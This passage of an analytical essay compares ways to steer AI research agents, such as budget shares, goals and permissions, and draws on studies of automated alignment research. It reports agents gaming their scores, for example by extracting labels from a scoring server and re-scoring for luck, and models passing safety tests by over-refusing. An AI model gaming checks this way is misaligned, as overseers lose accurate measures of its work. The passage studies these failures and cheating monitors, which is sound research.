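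HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of inquiry. They also produced more low-impact papers, as expected of people who take more risks. According to the website Nintil, the effect is so large that it may be too good to be true, and it is doubtful that the approach would work beyond the narrow elite that HHMI funds. Azoulay has also said it is unclear how well the model would scale.

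HHMI grants were larger and longer and gave scientists more freedom, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of size and length. They asked professors at about 150 large US research institutions to imagine suddenly receiving a grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their research.

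Altering a grant by 15 to 30 per cent, a realistic amount, shifted the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Larger grants made them more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to try something less related to their current work, which suggests that a bigger budget may not broaden research. However, the professors were describing what they would do, and might behave differently with real money.

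Myers and Tham also estimated how professors trade money against time. They assumed that the value of a grant that pays an amount A over D years is proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ)

and found γ to be about 0.8. With that value, a scientist would give up about a quarter of one year's funding for an extra year, which is $50,000 on a grant that pays $200,000 a year. They conclude that the terms of a grant matter more for who applies than for what the winners do with it.

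### Money that replaces other money

A grant may have little effect on a scientist who has other funders. Among all scientists who applied for standard NIH grants between 1980 and 2000, winning one, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a rise of 7 per cent. Unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere, so much of the research the grants paid for would have gone ahead without them.

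The same substitution weakens earmarks. For example, a government that receives foreign aid for schools can spend less of its own money on schools and more on something else. Suppose a scientist has $500,000 a year from several sources and prefers to spend 60 per cent on topic A and 40 per cent on topic B. A funder adds $200,000 that she may spend only on B. She now has $700,000, and her preferred split is $420,000 for A and $280,000 for B. She reaches it by spending the new grant on B and moving $120,000 of her other money from B to A. The funder's accounts show all $200,000 going to B, but spending on B has risen by only $80,000. An unrestricted grant of the same size would have had the same effect.

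The earmark would constrain her only if the grant exceeded about $333,000. With a $400,000 grant, she would spend the whole grant on B and all her own money on A, although she would prefer to spend only $360,000 of her $900,000 on B. B would still gain only $200,000 from the grant.

### Unauthorised side projects

Scientists in companies can redirect their work without asking for money. Management researchers use the word bootlegging for research that employees pursue without official approval. In *Going underground* (2014), Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal argue that people in large firms do this to gain control over the direction of their work and avoid having to justify it. Hiding a project lets them explore unfamiliar areas and keeps managers from judging an idea too early. The researchers also find that employees who bootleg contribute more to their company's innovation.

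Criscuolo and ter Wal give the Post-it note as an example. In 1968 an employee developed a glue that did not stick as intended, and the company dropped the project. He kept working on it in secret, and six years later, with a colleague's help, came up with the idea of sticky notes. Stories like this one overstate the average benefit of side projects, because people don't usually retell the ones that failed.

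The usual explanation for underground innovation is that a company sets innovative goals but provides too little money, so some employees pursue the goals without permission. In *The nature of underground innovation*, de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025) cite anecdotal cases that don't fit the idea that these employees are working for the company's benefit. If those cases are accurate, a manager who discovers a hidden project can't assume it serves the company just because employees often mean well.

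### From scientists to research agents

Research agents have no equipment, career or reputation tying them to a topic, and a director can give one a new question by editing a sentence in its instructions. The agents in *IdeaTaste* readily took up assigned topics, so the director shouldn't need to offer anything like Myers's fourfold increase in funding to get agents to switch topics.

An agent may still face some of the penalty for moving. After a month on A, it may have built up notes, data sets and a harness that are of little use on B. Its language model may also have been trained on more text about A than about B. Either would make the first units spent on B less productive, though the loss would probably be much smaller than for a scientist who has to learn a new field.

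The difficulty of switching fields also keeps scientists on a topic when nobody is watching. A virologist who moves to Zika will probably stay close to viruses, because leaving would be hard. An agent can change its question at almost any step and lose very little. This makes it easy to redirect, but it may also drift more easily, as the agents in *A Society of Researchers* did when a call named no direction. The change in scientists' work faded over four or five years, but an agent could drop a topic at the start of its next run if its new instructions leave it out and it keeps no record of the old ones.

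Funders of human science also benefit because their calls attract specialists who already work near the topic and know whether they have something to contribute. A laboratory that runs copies of one model does not get this benefit, because every copy has the same training. The director could choose different models for directions A and B, but she would first need to test them on both.

The gap between project descriptions and published papers probably carries over to automated research, since agents also write plans before they do the work. A director who measures the mix of research from approved proposals would then overestimate her control over it, so she would do better to classify finished experiments.

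How easily units move between directions depends on how the accounts are set up. An agent that holds units for both A and B is in the same position as the scientist with several funders. The director can stop units from moving by giving each direction its own agents and an account that other agents can't use, though B's agents could still choose questions that mainly help A. Unlike the scientist, the director's agents have no outside funders, as long as the platform meters everything they use.

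The HHMI results are harder to apply to agents, because they depend on how people respond to the risk of losing their funding. Myers and Tham found that longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among professors who already had secure jobs, and an agent has no job to lose. But an allocation policy can still penalise early failure, and PrimeScientist's rule for removing weak branches works much like a funder that refuses renewal after one failed project. Giving new plans several attempts before judging them would be closer to HHMI's approach, but would spend more units on plans that turn out to be bad.

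Companies may gain from tolerating some hidden work by their scientists, but the case for tolerating it in agents is weaker, because the agents' least conventional proposals did worst in Zhong and colleagues' ratings. If the director wants agents to explore ideas that nobody assigned, she can openly set aside a few units for that work, so that the platform still records what they ran.

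## How do budget shares compare with explicit goals?

Instead of dividing units between A and B, the director could give her agents an explicit goal. Anthropic studied research agents with explicit goals in two studies, published in April and August 2026. In both, each team of agents had a score to raise, and the researchers varied how much direction the agents received at the start.

### Nine agents with one score

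The April study is about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the more capable AI. The small model labelled training examples, some of them wrongly, and the larger model learned from those labels. On the main task, each example was a pair of chat answers, and the label marked the one people would prefer. The agents had to find training methods that let the larger model overcome its teacher's mistakes. Their score was the performance gap recovered,

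(s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the small model's performance, c is what the larger model achieves with correct labels, and s is what it achieves with the small model's labels. If w is 60 per cent and c is 80 per cent, a method that reaches 75 per cent scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls, or $22 an hour. Each copy had its own sandbox, shared a forum and code store with the others, and could submit predictions to a scoring server any number of times. The copies worked far more hours than the two researchers, and unlimited scoring let them tune their methods on the test questions.

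According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. One was to try tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine had no starting points. Its members soon settled on similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human score, or below 0.69.

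Wen and colleagues tracked the variety of ideas by sorting them into eleven families of methods and computing the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in a family. Entropy is 0 bits when all nine agents work in one family and 3.17 bits when each works in a different one. The entropy of the team without starting points soon collapsed as its agents concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The other team's agents stayed spread across families.

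Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people played in this research. Nine vague suggestions can't have taken the researchers long, and they seem to have added at least 0.28 to the score. But each condition had only one team, and the agents in a team shared their findings, so nine agents don't count as nine separate trials.

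More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. During development, Wen and colleagues prescribed a workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained in full and analysed the results. Agents did better without it, because they could start with a small experiment on whatever assumption the idea depended on. Giving them specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance also worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Many of those ideas sounded good but failed, and agents that committed to them wasted compute. Wen and colleagues did not test these findings at full scale.

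They also have doubts about search rules that choose the next idea by its score alone. If a run fails because training became unstable, such a rule may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the logs can fix the setting and try again. Yu and colleagues' PrimeScientist also takes the remaining budget into account, but it too can drop a plan after one poor score.

Some structure may still help. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a built-in supervisor kept each agent on its chosen direction for a period the agent had set in its proposal. On a test problem, agents recovered 75.8 per cent of the known findings with both the supervisor and a step that made them reflect on the wider question, and 57.9 per cent with neither. The experiment removed both features at once, so either may account for the drop. Unlike the April workflow, which fixed the steps,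 the supervisor fixed the direction and let the agent choose the steps.

### Gamed scores and a failed transfer

The April agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the larger model to choose that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught using such tricks.

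Wen and colleagues considered a budget on how often agents could request a score, as a way to stop them from gaming it. Only very tight limits, such as about ten requests over hundreds of hours, suppressed the gaming. At any practical limit, the agents planned their requests more carefully and still gamed the score.

The winning methods also worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and another scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. The researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

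### Ten alignment failures with one target each

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger study in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests). For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again.

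The goal was harder to game than April's. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure, calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each, and took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third averages 53 per cent, but its geometric mean is zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, had another copy of Claude read each program before it ran, and tested the winners on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

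Anthropic reports that the teams closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten winners beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 per cent of the gap on simulated conversations that test for misbehaviour. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent.

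Chen and colleagues also tested a narrower goal by scoring one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent. Three more teams each had to raise the score on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three succeeded, but the average change on the measures they had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

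A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for methods that passed. The winning model's score for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by as much as 12 points, but all ten passed the check on that score because the samples were too small to establish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

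A monitor flagged only 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had re-scored the same model hoping for a luckier result. None of the 39 became a winner. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study qualifies April's finding about starting points. Thirty runs that began with an idea from an experienced safety researcher did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, the researchers also compared teams with no human idea, one shared idea and five different ideas, with seven runs of each. Teams with no human idea finished highest, but the differences were within the margin of error. Five different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. That is equivalent to using 3.7 families of methods equally instead of 2.8. This advantage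 disappeared after about 20 methods, and in the second half all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or little more than one family.

Several differences could explain why starting points helped in April and not in August. The April starting points were vague, while the August ones were complete proposals that agents had to implement before changing them. The August agents also first read a shared survey of earlier methods. Or one family may work best against jailbreaks, in which case agents lose little by converging on it.

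### Why parallel agents converge

Other systems show the same convergence. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents had to improve a model by choosing training data. Within an hour, all four had picked the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and none compared it with an alternative. They looked at 43 of the 447 data sets available. Attempts to diversify failed, and by the fourth day all four agents were refining one model.

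*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no noticeable benefit from changing the random seed or mixing different models. This fits Bisht and colleagues' finding that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that the breadth of agents' ideas is 7.5 per cent lower than that of human papers in the same research areas.

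A single agent can also get stuck, because one long run tends to settle on an idea and refine it. Many short runs try more ideas but develop none of them far. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes alternating between the two within a fixed total budget. Several agents each get a small exploration budget, and the one with the highest score continues alone until it has used a second budget. New agents then start from its files with an empty history, and the cycle repeats until the total runs out.

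A starting point shapes the first experiments, after which the agents choose whatever raises their score. A budget share keeps limiting them for as long as somebody enforces it. If the April researchers had reserved a ninth of the GPU time for each of nine directions, the agents could not all have moved into self-training, but they would also have kept spending GPU time on directions that had already failed.

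### What each lever requires

The four levers (ways of steering the agents) ask different things of the director:

| Lever | What she must know in advance | What the agent still decides | How it fails | What she can check cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget share | Which directions matter, and roughly how much | The questions, the methods and when to stop | The agent spends the units on weak or mislabelled work | How many units each account used |
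| Starting point | Several approaches worth trying | Everything after the first experiments | The agents drift to the same approach | Which family each new method belongs to |
| Explicit goal | A measure that stays valid when agents try to raise it | How to reach it | The agent games the measure or harms something it leaves out | The score, and a hidden test if she has one |
| Permission | Which tools, data or methods to rule out | Anything still allowed | It rules out the best method, or the agent reaches the same end by an allowed route | Whether a request breaks the rule |

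Permissions can affect results as strongly as goals do. When Chen and colleagues let the agents use any training method against sycophancy, the best method closed 26.4 per cent of the gap. When the agents could only train the model on example answers, the best method closed 4.5 per cent, although the agents tried more methods in that run than in any other. Allowing one more technique, in which a model learns to imitate a better-behaved version of itself, raised the result to 18.7 per cent, and 84 per cent of the methods that passed the ability check then used that technique. Chen and colleagues ran each variant once, as Meng and colleagues did with the restricted tracks in RSIGym.

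### When a goal works better

Agents given an explicit goal try to raise a measure, so the goal's value depends on how closely that measure tracks what the director wants. Suppose the agents try 150 methods for B and she keeps the one with the highest score. If the methods' scores and true values both follow bell curves with correlation r, the best score will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the expected true value of her choice will be 2.6 × r standard deviations above the average. She gains 2.1 standard deviations if r is 0.8, but only about 0.3 if r is 0.1. If r is negative, trying more methods makes the expected result worse. If she sets only a budget share, with no score, she gets whatever the agents judge to be good. A goal therefore works better than a share when the measure is a better guide than the agents' own judgement.

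Direction A meets that condition fairly well because its aim is to raise test scores. Alignment failures also meet it fairly well when there are several independent benchmarks. The main objection to goals is that r falls as agents search for ways to raise the score. Some of these ways are unforeseen, and each trick the agents find weakens the link between the score and what the director wants. August's safeguards are the best reply so far, because several benchmarks, a hidden test and a monitor together kept cheating methods from winning. But a hidden test has to differ in kind from the visible one. In April, tricks on the mathematics and coding tasks also worked on the separate test questions, because those questions contained the same patterns.

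The safeguards also depend on existing benchmarks. Another version of the August paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### When a share works better

Some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare. Others may appear only when a model works for days, so each test is slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In a laboratory, agents with one overall score to raise would tend to leave alignment work for capability work. Reserving a share of the budget for alignment would prevent that.

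Agents can neglect an aim that is hard to measure even when their instructions mention it. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain puzzling scientific observations and told them that another scientist would judge both their predictions and their insights. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4 per cent on prediction, close to human scientists' 48.8, but 29.4 per cent on insight, where the humans scored 69.7. On two tasks, listing the insight questions as explicit targets raised the insight scores, so a more specific goal can recover part of the shortfall, but only if somebody already knows which questions to ask.

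In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), giving an agent secondary measures and explaining why each one mattered reduced its fixation on its main metric but did not eliminate it. The agent never questioned the main metric, which it had no power to change. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues more generally that no metric can settle which directions to pursue or abandon.

A share sets only how much effort goes into a problem, so without a score the director may not notice that the effort achieved nothing. Her split may also be wrong, and as the quota example showed, enforcing a wrong split can do as much harm as an agent's bias. She can limit the first risk by reading a sample of the work and spending part of the share on better measures. Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in this kind of research. The director could give 20 of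 B's 80 units to agents that build tests for unsafe behaviour and the other 60 to agents that try to pass them. The two groups need to be separate, or the agents could write tests that their own methods pass easily.

A budget share can also preserve variety, but the evidence for this use is mixed. Across August's ten failures, the breadth of a team's ideas did not predict its progress. In another August experiment, agents could train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising. These methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the score. On the simulated conversations, the surprising method for reducing power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the one for reducing sycophancy was worse. Variety is most useful when the director doubts the score, because methods from different families are less likely to exploit the same flaw in it.

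### Shares inside a goal

Some systems combine budget shares with explicit goals. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), an agent improved a metric for mobile networks but could open at most six families of model designs. Each new family got a fixed number of experiments before the agent could drop it. The researchers added these rules after an earlier run in which the agent opened seventeen families, tried each once and tuned none. *Praxist* (2026) caps the share of first-round experiments that any one type of mechanism may take, then treats the caps as targets in later rounds. Based on a single run, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) suggests requiring every k-th hypothesis to use an untried mechanism, however unlikely the agent thinks it is to succeed. With k at 5, that reserves a fifth of all attempts for untried mechanisms.

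In such systems, the agent uses the goal to choose the best experiment within each family, and the shares keep it from putting everything into an early leader or spreading its budget too thinly. A director who wanted to use both a goal and shares for B could fix B's budget at 80 units, divide it among three or four approaches with a minimum for each, and compare scores only within each approach.

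### An experiment nobody seems to have run

The two Anthropic studies varied the agents' starting points and the amount of structure, but not budget shares. Agents in the April study started from only a vague suggestion, and those in the August study could drop a human idea after giving it a fair try. No experiment found so far varies both the goals agents pursue and how their budget is divided among research directions.

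*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this comparison, because it tested a spending rule in combination with different instructions. Agents used a fixed budget to buy observations and experiments, and tried to identify which variables directly cause an outcome in simulated data. A budget 125 times larger raised the rate of correct answers from 17 to 78 per cent, but mostly by letting agents test more candidates, since they still rarely ran a controlled experiment. A cap on the size of each purchase raised the rate of exact answers from 21 to 64 per cent, and with the cap in place the wording of the instructions no longer mattered. A spending rule can apparently correct a fault that instructions don't. But this rule limited single purchases rather than setting budget shares, and the researchers knew the right answers.

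A direct comparison would keep the total at 100 units, give B 20, 50 or 80 of them, and give B's agents either a score to raise or only a description of the question. Independent readers would classify the finished experiments without knowing which condition they came from. If the mix of research followed the units whether or not B's agents had a score, budget shares would be steering the work without an explicit goal. If it followed them only when the agents had a score, the agents would need a goal before a share had much effect. With ten runs in each of the six conditions and one agent working for 48 hours in each run, the comparison would cost about $63,000 at April's rate of $22 an hour.
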